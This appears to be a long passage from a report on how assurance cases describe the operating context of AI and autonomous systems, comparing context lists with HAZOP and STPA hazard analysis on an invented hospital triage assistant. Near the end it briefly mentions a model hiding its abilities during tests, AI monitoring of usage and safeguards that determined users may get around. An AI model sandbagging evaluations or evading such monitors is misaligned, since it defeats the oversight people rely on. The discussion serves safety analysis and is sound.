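| Application or domain | human health | whether the classifier is meant for a specialist's clinic or a phone at home |
| Users and agents | end user | whether this is the doctor who reads the result or the patient |
| Vector | training data | which skin tones the training images covered, and how well |
| Protected characteristic | race | the range of skin tones on which the classifier works |
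| Assets | data | whose data, and what could happen to it |

The row works well as a prompt for finding hazards. An assessor who has to fill in the fourth column for a medical product will ask whether the product fails more often for some patients, which they might never ask if the list covered only cameras, lighting and software versions.

It is much weaker as a description of context. The end user of a phone app may be the patient, but in a clinic the doctor uses the classifier and the patient bears the harm. The separate "model subject" entry in Khlaaf's list would fit the patient better. The fourth column also names race, while the trigger is skin tone. Two people of the same race can have very different skin tones, and the classifier receives only the picture.

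To turn this row into a limit on use, the developers would have to measure skin tone in the images, find the range over which the classifier misses acceptably few cancers, and write that range into the assurance case. The clinic would then need another way to examine everyone outside the range. If it had none, those patients would get a worse service or none, but the case might still be sound because it would make no claim about them. This is a good reason to record who falls outside the limits as well as the limits.

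Khlaaf's template rates the hazard 2B, meaning critical severity and probable frequency. Both ratings are debatable. The severity could be catastrophic, the highest category, because that category includes death and a missed skin cancer can kill. The frequency depends on how many patients have skin unlike that in the training data, so a clinic in Nairobi and one in Oslo should get different frequency ratings. None of the template's five columns records that number. Khlaaf says that estimating likelihoods is beyond the scope of the paper, but a hospital that copied the row would have to estimate the frequency for its own patients.

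### Whether the dimensions are independent

Two dimensions are independent if setting one does not restrict the other. The driving dimensions are not independent. Pedestrians may not use motorways, so the choice of road type partly determines the traffic. Rain belongs to environmental conditions and a wet road to scenery, but heavy rain will wet any uncovered road. ISO notes that a geographical boundary may imply many of the other attributes.

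ISO has authors record the relationships between dimensions. For example, a vehicle might be limited to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. EASA does much the same with its linked ranges. Both approaches work as long as somebody knows about the relationship, but it may take a test or an accident to reveal it.

The general lists also contain entries that overlap in wording. In Khlaaf's list, data appears under both vector and assets, so the skin-cancer row mentions it twice. "Birth" also appears in two of the list's nineteen protected characteristics. Khlaaf acknowledges the overlap between categories and advises assessors to interpret each entry according to the purpose of its category. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues include local regulations under geographical location and also have a separate factor for regulatory compliance.

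This does little harm when somebody is looking for hazards, since considering data twice takes a few minutes. It matters more when a developer reports what share of the categories, or of their combinations, the tests have covered. Some of those combinations are duplicates and others cannot occur, so the percentage may mean very little.

### Whether each entry is a condition of operation

A person or a sensor should be able to check a condition of operation at the time of use, so that somebody can hold the system back when the condition is not met. Rainfall and the presence of a trained overseer both qualify. Training data belongs in the description of the system or in the evidence, because the developers chose it earlier and it is the same in every clinic that uses that version of the model.

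By this test, much of Khlaaf's taxonomy does not describe an operational context. Another of its example hazards is the distress of a worker who labels hateful material so that developers can train a model on it. A company should prevent that harm, but it happens before anybody operates the system. Khlaaf adopts the usual definition of an ODD and then builds something broader, a set of prompts for finding hazards across the system's life. The prompts are useful, but an author who copied all five headings into an assurance case as its operational context would mix the limits on use with the causes and victims of harm.

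An assurance case should include a protected characteristic in the system's operating limits if it changes how well the system works, and otherwise use it to break down the test results. Age belongs in the limits for a diagnostic tool that developers have tested only on adults, as does language for a speech recogniser and pregnancy for a program that suggests drug doses. Marital status rarely determines whether a system works, but an assessor may still want to know whether errors are more common for one group than another.

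Assets are mostly things that somebody could lose, and money or a building is not a condition under which a model operates. Compute and staff are harder to classify. A company that runs a model on rented servers might need to list compute twice, as a condition (enough capacity to answer within two seconds) and as an asset that an attacker could take away.

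## Deriving the context from hazard analysis

A context framework supplies headings, but the author still has to decide which conditions under each heading affect safety. To decide, safety engineers using structured context analysis write a rough description of the setting, look for hazards in it, and add any condition they find affects one of those hazards. For example, they might add a building's lighting because a robot's camera misses obstacles in the dark.

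SACE, York's guidance on autonomous systems, covers this work in the first of its eight stages. Hawkins and colleagues issued version 1.1 in July 2026, but most of the changes concern the last stage, verification, so the first stage has changed little since 2022.

### York's first stage

The developers begin with a concept definition, a written account of what users want from the system. It might be a set of use cases, and stakeholders should agree to it. The developers then turn the concept into a description of the operating context through three activities.

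First, the developers define the system's autonomous capabilities, meaning what it does on its own. This is often only part of what it does. The robot that carries packages around an office drives itself but cannot load or unload them, so it relies on a person to load them safely. Where a person shares a task with the system or supervises it, the developers should also write down who is responsible for what.

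The second activity is to define and validate the operational domain model (ODM), York's model of what the system must interact with safely. Developers always make assumptions about when, where and in what conditions a system will work, and the ODM makes those assumptions explicit. It should include things unrelated to the task. The office robot will meet visitors, other robots and whatever is on the floor, as well as the sender and recipient of a package. To validate the ODM, the developers check that its scope and level of detail are appropriate and record the result. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, the entry "people" is too coarse, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety.

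Third, the developers define and validate the operating scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues define a scene as a snapshot, such as a corridor with furniture, artificial light, a robot and some staff, and a scenario as a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events. In one of their examples, the robot and a member of staff approach the same right-angled corner from opposite directions. An ODM can list corridors and people without revealing the danger of a collision, which becomes apparent only when somebody imagines the robot and the person moving. Experienced reviewers then look for missing scenarios.

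A fourth activity puts the results into the safety argument. Developers will usually go back and forth between the activities, because the capabilities have to suit the ODM and later findings may widen or narrow the ODM.

### From a scenario to a new condition

The analyst identifies hazards in the second stage of the guidance. The analyst divides each scenario into steps and marks the points where the system needs information, such as whether there is an obstacle in its path, and the points where it has to choose what to do. For each choice, the analyst compares the actual situation, the situation as the system represents it, and the actions the system could take.

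The office robot can carry on, slow down, go around an object, or stop and wait. The object may or may not be there, and the robot may or may not believe it is, so the four actions give sixteen combinations. A few are impossible, since the robot cannot steer around an object it has not noticed. If the object is there and the robot carries on unaware, they collide. Stopping can also be hazardous, because a stationary robot may block a corridor, and a driverless car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there may be hit from behind.

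The analyst then asks what would make each outcome worse, and the answer is often a feature of the setting. Hawkins and colleagues note that a collision that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones, and that the robot's wheels may slip when it brakes on a wet floor. A developer whose ODM contained only "people" and "floors" now has a reason to distinguish children from adults and wet floors from dry ones. Recording that reason beside the entry is useful because later readers can see which hazard to re-examine before deleting the entry.

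### Starting with little detail

Osborne and Hawkins turn this back-and-forth into a cycle that restarts with each design decision. After each decision, the team refines the context description, analyses safety and sets safety requirements, including any limits for reduced operation. The context description covers the capabilities, the ODM and the scenarios, and when one changes, the team has to reassess the other two.

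Osborne and Hawkins considered two ways to write the first version. One was to list everything that might ever appear in the building, with its size, texture, colour and opacity, and the height, age and clothing of every kind of person. They rejected this approach partly because it takes so long, and partly because it implies that the robot must detect and classify everything on the list. The team may then pay for sensing that the robot does not need, or fit its algorithms too closely to the training data.

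They prefer to start with very little detail. For an office, the first version might list only moving objects, which are either living or mechanical, and static ones such as furniture, walls, floors and doors. At this point, the team knows that the robot must detect objects to keep its distance from them, but not yet whether it must also tell a chair from a filing cabinet.

Their example of moisture shows why some details cannot be settled early. A spilled drink can wet a floor just as rain can, so "rainfall", the term an analyst might choose, is too narrow. Safety depends on whether the wheels grip and the camera produces a usable image, and that depends on the tyres and the camera, which nobody has chosen yet.

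This is a good argument against filling in the whole description at the start, but details can still be missed, because somebody has to think of a detail before the analysis can show that it matters. An analyst who sees the word "door" in a model may not consider that some doors are made of glass. A sparse first version therefore depends heavily on what the people doing the analysis already know about sensors, buildings and accidents.

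### The office delivery robot

Osborne and Hawkins tried the method on the delivery robots their university was developing. Anyone in the building could call a robot, hand it a small package and send it to another person. The table shows the project over nearly two rounds of the cycle.

| Step | What the team did or learned | What changed in the context description |
|---|---|---|
| First concept | The robot would deliver small packages around an office | General capabilities only: sense, understand, decide, act |
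| User requirements | Stairways and toilets were off limits; people would need the robots for part of a working day | Prohibited areas and period of use; a simple model of rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift |
| First safety analyses | The robot had to keep a minimum distance from objects, and some static objects might be hard for sensors to detect | A list of conditions that would take the robot outside its ODM |
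| Choice of sensors and software | The team knew how the robot would sense its surroundings, and had details of the building's lighting | Specific sensing capabilities; values for the angle, brightness and temperature of the light; a cardboard box, a five-castor chair and a transparent container |
| Laboratory tests | No single sensor detected all three objects in all the lighting conditions | Combinations of equipment state and lighting that would take the robot outside its ODM |

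The customer banned the robot from stairways and toilets. Osborne and Hawkins do not count the ban as a safety requirement, though it may incidentally make the robot safer. The distinction would matter if the customer later wanted deliveries to a room up a few steps. Nobody would have analysed how the robot behaves near a drop, so removing the ban could affect safety even if it seemed a small change to the service. The ban also added work, since the team had to consider what happens when a planned route crosses a forbidden zone.

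That is one of twelve complications listed for a single scenario, in which the robot follows a planned path. Others include a blind corner, a flat battery and lighting that becomes too dark or too bright. Any of them may occur together, so there are up to 4,095 combinations. Osborne and Hawkins found these hard to track in text, so they used activity diagrams, a kind of flow chart.

The team began its safety analysis with a study of the robot's decisions, like the one in York's second stage, and then did a more detailed hazard study. The hazard study led the team to ask which ordinary objects might defeat the available sensors. After choosing the sensors, the team could name the three objects in the table. Each was included because an analysis had identified it as a difficulty for this robot, so the three would look like an odd selection in a general list of office contents.

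The tests then changed how the description treated darkness. With no lighting, the robot needed at least two sources of data to detect static objects. These were the LiDAR and what Osborne and Hawkins call the "Point Cloud", a set of 3D points that presumably came from a depth camera. A dark corridor could therefore be inside the ODM while both were working and outside it when either failed. The robot had to track the state of its own equipment, so the team decided to acquire health monitoring, and that design decision began the third round.

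Osborne and Hawkins summarize the tests without saying which sensor missed which object or how many trials they ran, so the results are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence of how well the robot detects objects. The lighting values came from the building's design, and someone would still have to check them against the installed lamps.

### HAZOP

The second, more detailed study was a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a technique engineers developed for chemical plants in the early 1970s. A team divides the system into elements, chooses parameters for each, and combines them with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late" to suggest possible deviations from the design. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve that produces too much flow, where the valve is the element, flow is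 the parameter and "too much" is the guide word. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and what protection exists.

Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, adapted the technique for robots that work close to people. One was a motorised walking frame that helps patients in elderly care centres stand, walk and sit down. Before the robot raises a patient, its battery must hold enough charge to help them stand and sit down again. With the guide word "no", the analyst supposes that this condition fails and the robot starts anyway. The robot then stops partway, and the patient may lose their balance and fall. Guiochet recommended calculating the highest possible power consumption beforehand and relying on the lowest estimate of the remaining charge. With "late", the analyst would suppose that the robot checks the battery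 only after the patient has begun to rise.

Standing up has nine such conditions, and Guiochet uses six guide words, so this one task produces 54 possible deviations. For the whole walking frame, the analyst considered 317 such deviations and made recommendations for 72 of them. Another 676 deviations concerned the messages and physical contact between robot and patient. The work took less than half a person-month for each of the three robots Guiochet's group studied, which seems reasonable for a machine that lifts frail people.

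The study of the walking frame found every hazard an earlier workshop had found, and several more. One new hazard was that the robot might get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. A description that covered only the patient and the robot's task would have left out those staff.

Guiochet also admits that the tables do not record environmental conditions, although the same scenario may go wrong in different ways in bright and dim light. This omission matters a great deal when defining the operational context, since light separated safe from unsafe operation for the office robot. Osborne and Hawkins get around the problem by applying deviations to the elements of the ODM as well as to the robot's tasks, so that "less light" becomes a deviation to investigate.

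The guide words need adapting too, because the standard has none for the tasks of an automated vehicle. For a system that detects objects, Hawkins and colleagues interpret "more" as detecting several objects where there is only one, and "part of" as detecting only part of an object. They also suggest adding "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a modified HAZOP for perception that also covers the effects of the environment on sensors and the characteristic errors of machine-learning models.

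### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from who or what controls each process and the feedback they receive. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that many accidents happen without any component failing. In one of their examples, an aircraft's thrust reversers are meant to slow it after touchdown, so software prevents pilots from using them in the air. The software detects a landing partly from the weight on the wheels and how fast they are spinning. On a very wet runway, the wheels slid over the water, the software did not detect the landing, and the plane ran off the end of the runway. Every part worked as designed, but the designers had not allowed for that much water.

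An STPA analyst works in four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the system boundary.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram with commands going down and feedback coming up.
3. Find the commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances.
4. Work out how those unsafe commands could come about, for instance because the controller has a false picture of the situation.

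Leveson and Thomas work through the automatic wheel brakes of an aircraft. The crew arms the brake controller, the controller commands the brakes, and sensors report wheel speed and the weight on the wheels. The command to brake can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not give it while the aircraft is rolling after landing.
- The controller gives it during a normal take-off.
- The controller gives it too late after touchdown.
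- The controller stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Each description of an unsafe command includes the circumstances that make it unsafe. Leveson and Thomas insist on this because nobody can judge a command on its own. Braking, for example, is necessary on landing but dangerous during take-off. The technique is therefore well suited to describing a context, since the analyst has to identify part of it for every unsafe command.

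For example, the office robot's command to drive off would be unsafe if it came while somebody was still loading a package. The analyst would ask how the robot detects that the person has finished. If the person presses a button to signal this, the context description has to include people who know about the button, and a visitor may not. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists human confusion and flawed assumptions among the causes that STPA can reveal.

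STPA does not require a physical machine. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies much the same four questions to the control actions around an advanced AI system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers the hazard that a deployed model's capabilities or autonomy exceed what its safeguards can handle. If that happens, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover. If the model is restricted, the hazard analysis directly sets a limit on the operational context.

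Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that HAZOP and other older techniques found, plus many more, at a much lower cost. They helped develop STPA, and the only references their handbook gives for these comparisons are presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. Guiochet objects that STPA does not model scenarios, and that treating a user as a "controller" is unclear when a robot and a person interact. Leveson and Thomas also say that a control structure does not usually show physical relationships such as how close two things are. That is a serious gap for a robot that might hit a glass door.

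HAZOP and STPA seem to complement each other. HAZOP is better for finding which features of a place could upset the robot's sensing and movement, while STPA is better for finding which people and signals the robot depends on. Hawkins and colleagues recommend a technique such as HAZOP while the design is still abstract, and they name both as ways to analyse what could happen outside the ODM.

### What the method needs

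The results of both techniques depend on who applies them. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) leaves the choice of what to vary about each element to expert knowledge. Guiochet found that engineers could learn HAZOP in a few days, but that turning the completed tables into a good list of hazards took a high level of expertise. Two analysts may interpret the same guide word differently. A hospital or small company without a safety engineer would probably have to hire one, who would still need help from people who know the building and the work.

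The method also needs a design. An STPA analyst can start from a rough concept with a single controller, one command and one process, but the team at York could not name the three difficult objects until it had chosen the sensors. A context description derived this way applies to a particular version of the system, and the author should record which one. If a supplier replaces the LiDAR with a cheaper model, the list of difficult objects may be wrong even though nothing in the office has changed.

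Changes to the office are easier to miss than the design decisions that begin each round of the cycle, because the developers make those decisions themselves. A facilities manager who installs a glass partition may not know that a context description exists. Osborne and Hawkins require a reassessment when any part of the context changes, but someone has to tell the safety team about the change.

The evidence that the method works is still limited. Osborne and Hawkins tried it in only one application, drew all their models by hand, and acknowledged that they had not yet integrated the process with safety engineering practice. They wanted further rounds before being confident that it works throughout a system's life. They also did not compare their results with those of a second team describing the same robot in another way, so nobody knows how many hazards a full inventory of the office would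 have caught or missed.

SACE has a longer record, but McDermid and colleagues wrote in 2024 that engineers had used it less than its companion guidance on machine learning. They also wrote that their approach was not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs. The 2026 version still refers to planned case studies that will provide fuller examples.

A team also cannot reuse the finished description unchanged at another site. If the university lent its delivery robot to a hospital, the cardboard box and the chair would probably still be relevant, but the team would have to redo the hazard study to account for patients, trolleys and trailing tubes.

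## The two approaches compared on one system

This section compares the two approaches on an invented example. Hospital A uses a language model to help sort patients in its emergency department. A triage nurse types a note about each adult who arrives, the model proposes one of five categories based on the note, and the nurse confirms or changes the proposal. Category 1 is for patients who need life-saving treatment at once, and category 5 is for those who can safely wait longest.

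Hospitals already use similar tools. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* reports a survey of nurses in nine emergency departments in Shanghai. Their system takes vital signs from the hospital's records, analyses the patient's complaint and recommends a category.

### Filling in the list

Of the published frameworks, Khlaaf's five categories probably fit the assistant best. Suppose a team at Hospital A fills them in and adds rows for permissions, scale and period, which Khlaaf's list hardly covers:

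| Dimension | Hospital A's first entry |
|---|---|
| Application or domain | human health: proposing a triage category for adults in one emergency department |
| Users and agents | triage nurses, who confirm every proposal; patients, whom the model assesses |
| Vector | notes written by nurses in one record system; one fixed model version |
| Protected characteristics | age: 18 or over; the rest left blank |
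| Assets | patient data; nurses' time |
| Permissions (added) | may read the note and propose a category; may not change the queue |
| Scale (added) | about 200 patients a day |
| Period (added) | twelve months, or until the supplier changes the model |

The team can't leave the fourth row as it is, because Khlaaf requires assessors to consider every category and subcategory, even those that nobody sees as a risk. That leaves eighteen more characteristics to consider. For most of them, such as marriage, the team finds nothing to follow up. For pregnancy, the team asks the supplier for test results on pregnant patients, but the supplier has none. The team also doesn't know whether the assistant treats patients of different sexes and races alike.

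In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a patient's stated sex and race affect how models triage them. They made twelve copies of each of about 200 emergency patients' records, identical except for sex and race, and had seven models triage them. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average category of 2.38 and white men 3.05, a difference of two-thirds of a category for the same symptoms. This pattern runs against the usual disparities in healthcare, so a team would have been unlikely to guess it. The models are old, and one of the seven, o3-mini, showed no significant differences, so Hospital A would have to test its own model. It should also test combinations of sex and race, since separate results for each could hide a difference like this one.

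The hospital may not have the data for such a test. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 39,375 cases from a Greek hospital but could not compare ethnic groups, because the hospital did not record ethnicity.

Their results also show why the third row fixes the model version. The models' agreement with the hospital's doctors ranged from 0.18 to 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The prompt matters too. When Lee and colleagues added forty example cases to GPT-4o's prompt, the share of patients it placed too low fell from 31.8% to 20.3% on one set of hospital records but rose from 12.8% to 17.3% on another. The team should therefore fix the prompt, including any examples, along with the model.

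### Tracing one hazard

A safety analyst would instead start with the hazard of an urgent patient being placed in a low-urgency category. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* describes the harm as delayed recognition of life-threatening illness. It also notes that even trained nurses may misclassify a substantial minority of patients, so the hazard existed before the assistant.

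Suppose that a 58-year-old woman arrives on a busy Monday evening with nausea, tiredness and an aching jaw. She is having a heart attack. Women often report these symptoms, and according to *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, algorithms trained largely on typical male cases can miss them. The analyst follows her through the department:

1. The nurse types "nausea, tired" and leaves out the jaw.
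2. The record system passes the note to the assistant as soon as the nurse saves it, before anyone has taken her pulse or blood pressure.
3. The assistant proposes category 4.
4. The nurse, who has 40 seconds per case, accepts the proposal unread.
5. The woman joins the back of the queue.

Every entry in the hospital's table was true that evening. The patient was an adult, a nurse had written the note in the right record system, the model was the fixed version, and a nurse confirmed the proposal. The safeguard still failed because nobody had written down what a nurse needs in order to check a proposal.

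The 40-second figure is invented and harsh. Triage nurses have 3 to 5 minutes to put together a patient's complaint, vital signs and history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. But that time could fall towards 40 seconds if a hospital cut triage staff because the assistant seemed to be doing the work.

The nurse's behaviour is realistic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These percentages can't be applied to triage nurses, because the AI was simulated and 12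 of its last 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Time pressure would probably make the problem worse at Hospital A, since *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, lists it among the factors that can lead clinicians to accept mistaken suggestions.

More time would not have solved everything. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Here the nurse wrote the note that the assistant read, so if the nurse didn't think the jaw was worth mentioning, a careful second look at the same note may not help.

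A rough calculation shows how much the risk to patients depends on the nurse. If the assistant places 2% of 200 daily patients too low, it misplaces four people a day. A nurse who reads the notes and catches three of these errors leaves one patient at risk, while a nurse who accepts every placement leaves all four at risk. A safety case that assumed the first nurse would understate the risk fourfold on evenings when the second is working.

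The analyst would also ask what happens if the assistant gives no usable answer. This is plausible, since Nedos and colleagues had to discard 2.1% to 9.6% of each model's answers, for instance because the model named a clinic that didn't exist. At Hospital A, a patient without a valid category might not appear in the queue at all.

### What each approach missed

The team would not have discovered the 40 seconds from the list. Khlaaf's categories include the "warm body", who is simply there, and an alert assessor might have wondered whether the nurse was one. But the team could truthfully have called the nurse's role "corrective" and moved on. They would need an account of one patient on one evening to see that a nurse who is corrective at ten in the morning can be a warm body at seven at night.

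The analyst followed one woman with one illness and varied what the nurse, the record system and the assistant did. They had no particular reason to vary the patient, so pregnancy would have come up only if someone had thought of it.

One finding needed both approaches. The list includes race, but not how race could affect a program that reads notes. An analyst who traces the hazard back from the note reaches the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates blood oxygen. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* reports that oximetry overestimates oxygen in patients with darker skin and can miss a dangerous shortage. The nurse would copy the reading into the note, and the assistant would treat a patient who was short of oxygen as stable. Testing the model on identical notes, as Lee and colleagues did, would not reveal this error because it is already in the note.

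### The nearest published trial

No published trial seems to compare a context framework with structured context analysis on the same AI system. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, found surprisingly little empirical work even on hazard analysis for whole AI systems.

The closest comparison comes from a London service that monitors patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran two workshops there on the same day for *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, each with a different group of five staff. One group used SWIFT, a form of brainstorming with "what if" prompts that is a little like working from a list. The other used HFMEA, which involves examining how each step of the work could fail, rating the failures and looking for causes.

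| | SWIFT (prompts) | HFMEA (step by step) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Of these, fully matched by the other group | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |

The HFMEA group gave the highest rating to twelve of the risks it wanted to pursue, and the SWIFT group had fully identified none of those twelve. But 33 of the SWIFT group's 61 risks were missing from the results of the longer HFMEA workshop. Potts and colleagues estimated from the overlap that the service might have 190 risks in all, which would mean that the two groups together missed many.

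It is hard to say how much of the difference came from the methods, since the groups also differed in their members and their time, and neither method exactly matches one of the two compared here. Perhaps the more useful finding is that both groups largely missed communication with family doctors, which earlier investigations had identified as a key problem. Both worked from the same diagram of tasks, which covered only what the service itself controlled. At Hospital A, a list and an analysis that both start when the nurse opens a note could miss whatever the ambulance crew said at the door.

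### Cost, reasons, comparison and access

A list takes much less work. Hospital A's team could fill in the table in an afternoon, although testing the blank entries would take longer. In one study covered by Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025) in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, Pawlicki's team applied STPA to a single radiotherapy process and recorded 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them, all of which somebody has to read. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes the resources STPA requires, rather than its value, as the main constraint on its use, and offers a language-model tool to help. Such tools introduce their own hazards. For example, someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description.

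Acting on the findings costs money too. If nurses at Hospital A really had 40 seconds for every patient, raising that to three minutes would take nearly eight more hours of nursing time a day. A manager will want a reason for that, and an analyst can point to the hazard. The entry "18 or over" came from the list without a reason, so if the department later wants to include 16-year-olds, nobody can tell from the entry whether the limit was set for medical reasons, because of missing tests or out of habit.

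Systems are easier to compare using lists than using the results of analyses. Two suppliers, or Hospital A and later Hospital B, can fill in the same rows, so a reader can compare their answers row by row. Hindmarsh and colleagues include a study by Teixeira's team in which three sites offering the same kind of radiotherapy identified 135, 104 and 146 possible failures. A regulator couldn't tell from the totals alone whether the sites differed or whether people had just counted failures differently.

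Lists also suit people who cannot see inside the system. Khlaaf had these people in mind, since many organisations that use AI had no part in developing it. But being unable to see inside hampers analysis less than it might seem. Hospital A knows nothing about the model's training, but it knows its own staffing, record system and queue better than the supplier does, and four of the five steps in the woman's case took place at the hospital. For its analysis, the hospital can treat the model as a black box that sometimes proposes the wrong category.

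The best argument for the list is that it includes things a team would not have thought of on its own. Defenders of analysis can reply that a completed row proves very little. In one of Khlaaf's own examples, a software fault that makes a car accelerate uncontrollably, the entry under protected characteristics is "N/A". That is sensible for the car, but a team could enter "N/A" for the triage assistant without considering the question.

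The best argument for analysis is that the team works only on details that affect safety, which is also Osborne and Hawkins's argument against listing everything first. The objection is that an analyst can leave out pregnancy without deciding to, and the finished description won't show that it is missing. A hospital should not rely on either approach alone, because the objections to both seem right.

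### Using both

Engineers have begun to combine the two approaches. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) mentions work by Nakashima and colleagues that combines STPA with a list of conditions for autonomous ships. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, did something similar for a self-parking car. They took broad headings such as weather and lighting from a standard vocabulary and linked them to the car's abilities. Then they traced the causes of a collision with a pedestrian to decide which conditions mattered. Detecting the pedestrian depended on conditions including fog and the angle of the sun, and braking in time also depended on whether the ground was wet, snowy or sandy.

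They also used simulations to adjust the limits automatically, and that step needs checking. For the same light, fog and sun conditions, one of their published rules puts a car travelling at 60 km/h outside the permitted conditions, while another puts it inside them if there is no rain.

Hospital A's team could work in the same order. It fills in the list quickly, traces its worst hazards with the list on the table, and then returns to each row to make it a limit on use, use it to break down test results, or dismiss it with a written reason. The result would be a context statement like this:

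| Condition | Found through | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patients aged 18 or over who are not pregnant | list | the supplier has no test results for anyone else |
| Notes written by triage nurses in Hospital A's record system | list | the supplier tested the assistant on notes of this kind |
| Vital signs entered before the assistant reads the note | analysis | an early note can hide an urgent case |
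| Oxygen readings from oximeters that the hospital has checked on darker skin | both | a falsely high reading makes a patient look stable |
| One fixed model version, prompt and set of examples | list | a change can move patients between categories |
| A nurse confirms every proposal and has at least three minutes per case | both | a hurried nurse may accept a wrong proposal unread |
| A nurse triages the patient unaided if the assistant gives no valid category | analysis | the patient might otherwise be missing from the queue |
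| The assistant can propose a category but cannot change the queue | list | a wrong proposal has no effect until a nurse accepts it |
| About 200 patients a day, for twelve months | list | more patients mean more errors and less time for each |

The department has to treat everyone, so sex and race are not limits here. The hospital would still report test results for each combination of sex and race that it has enough data to examine. The three minutes are provisional. The hospital could set a better figure by planting some wrong proposals in a training exercise and seeing how many the nurses catch at different speeds.

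A list alone is enough for a first look at a product, for comparing several products, or for a tool whose mistakes do little harm. Analysis alone makes sense mainly when a team is revising one part of a system it has already checked against a list. If a wrong output could injure someone, the team should do both, and if it has time for only one workshop, it should use the workshop to trace the worst hazard, consulting the list along the way.

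## Describing the context of a general-purpose model

Hospital A could describe the context of its triage assistant because the assistant performed one task for one group of users in one department. The company that developed the underlying language model has no such limits to describe. Its model may be writing a birthday poem, drafting a will and correcting the software of an infusion pump at the same time, for users the company does not know.

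*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a general-purpose model as one that developers create without explicitly considering the system it will be part of. It notes that developers rarely specify an intended context, and that the debate about the safety of such models has shifted from context to capability, meaning what a model can do and how well. An assurance case author who argues from capability still has to state the setting in which the claim holds.

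### Assessing each application separately

Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use and compares this to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. There is no standard way to assess a "generic" vehicle.

A separate assessment works well for a product like the triage assistant. A legal search tool built on the same model would fail in different ways and harm different people, so the hospital would learn little from a law firm's assessment.

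Khlaaf's rule works less well for a public chat service. Airline passengers don't find new uses for the plane, but people who use a chat service invent new ones every day, and the developer hears of few of them beforehand. Applied strictly, the rule would let a developer offer the model only for assessed uses, which might be reasonable but would end open-ended chat services.

Some dangers also depend little on the application. For example, a model that hides its abilities during tests is a concern in both a law firm and a hospital. Habli and colleagues compare such dangers to common cause failures, in which a single fault can defeat several parts of a system at once. If a thousand companies each assess only their own application, they will either repeat the same expensive tests or assume that somebody else has done them.

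### Accepting open-ended use

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, take the opposite view. They write about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and say that a safety case for such a model need not be restricted to a specific use. The context can be a widespread deployment in which many people use the model however they like. The author then has to specify who can access the model and in what ways. Their sketch of a case includes these entries:

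- Anyone with a free online account can use the model through an API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests.
- An AI assistant monitors activity and reports suspected breaches of the usage policy to a member of staff.
- The case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and scaffolding, and for some additional training.
- Once the model has improved by more than this allowance, the developer must prepare a new case.

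The sketch can leave out the task because its argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. If the model cannot give anybody serious help with a biological weapon, it doesn't matter whether the person asking is a student, a nurse or a terrorist.

Access still matters a great deal because the monitoring works only when requests pass through the developer's servers. If the developer published the model's weights (the numbers set during training), anybody could run the model without the monitoring and train it further.

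The allowance for additional training needs tighter wording. It covers training that uses "over 10%" of the original pre-training compute, so it has no upper limit. Buhl and colleagues presumably meant that training beyond 10% requires a new case.

A bigger limitation is that the sketch covers only very large harms. It treats a risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. A wrong triage category that kills one patient is far below that threshold. The same mistake in a thousand hospitals would also fall outside the case, unless someone counted the separate deaths as one event.

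The inability argument also fails once the model is capable of causing a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues expect developers of more dangerous systems to argue instead that their safeguards are effective or that the model will not use its abilities to cause one. It then matters again who the users are, because a filter that stops a curious amateur may not stop a well-funded team with hundreds of accounts.

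### Placing the model's case inside a wider one

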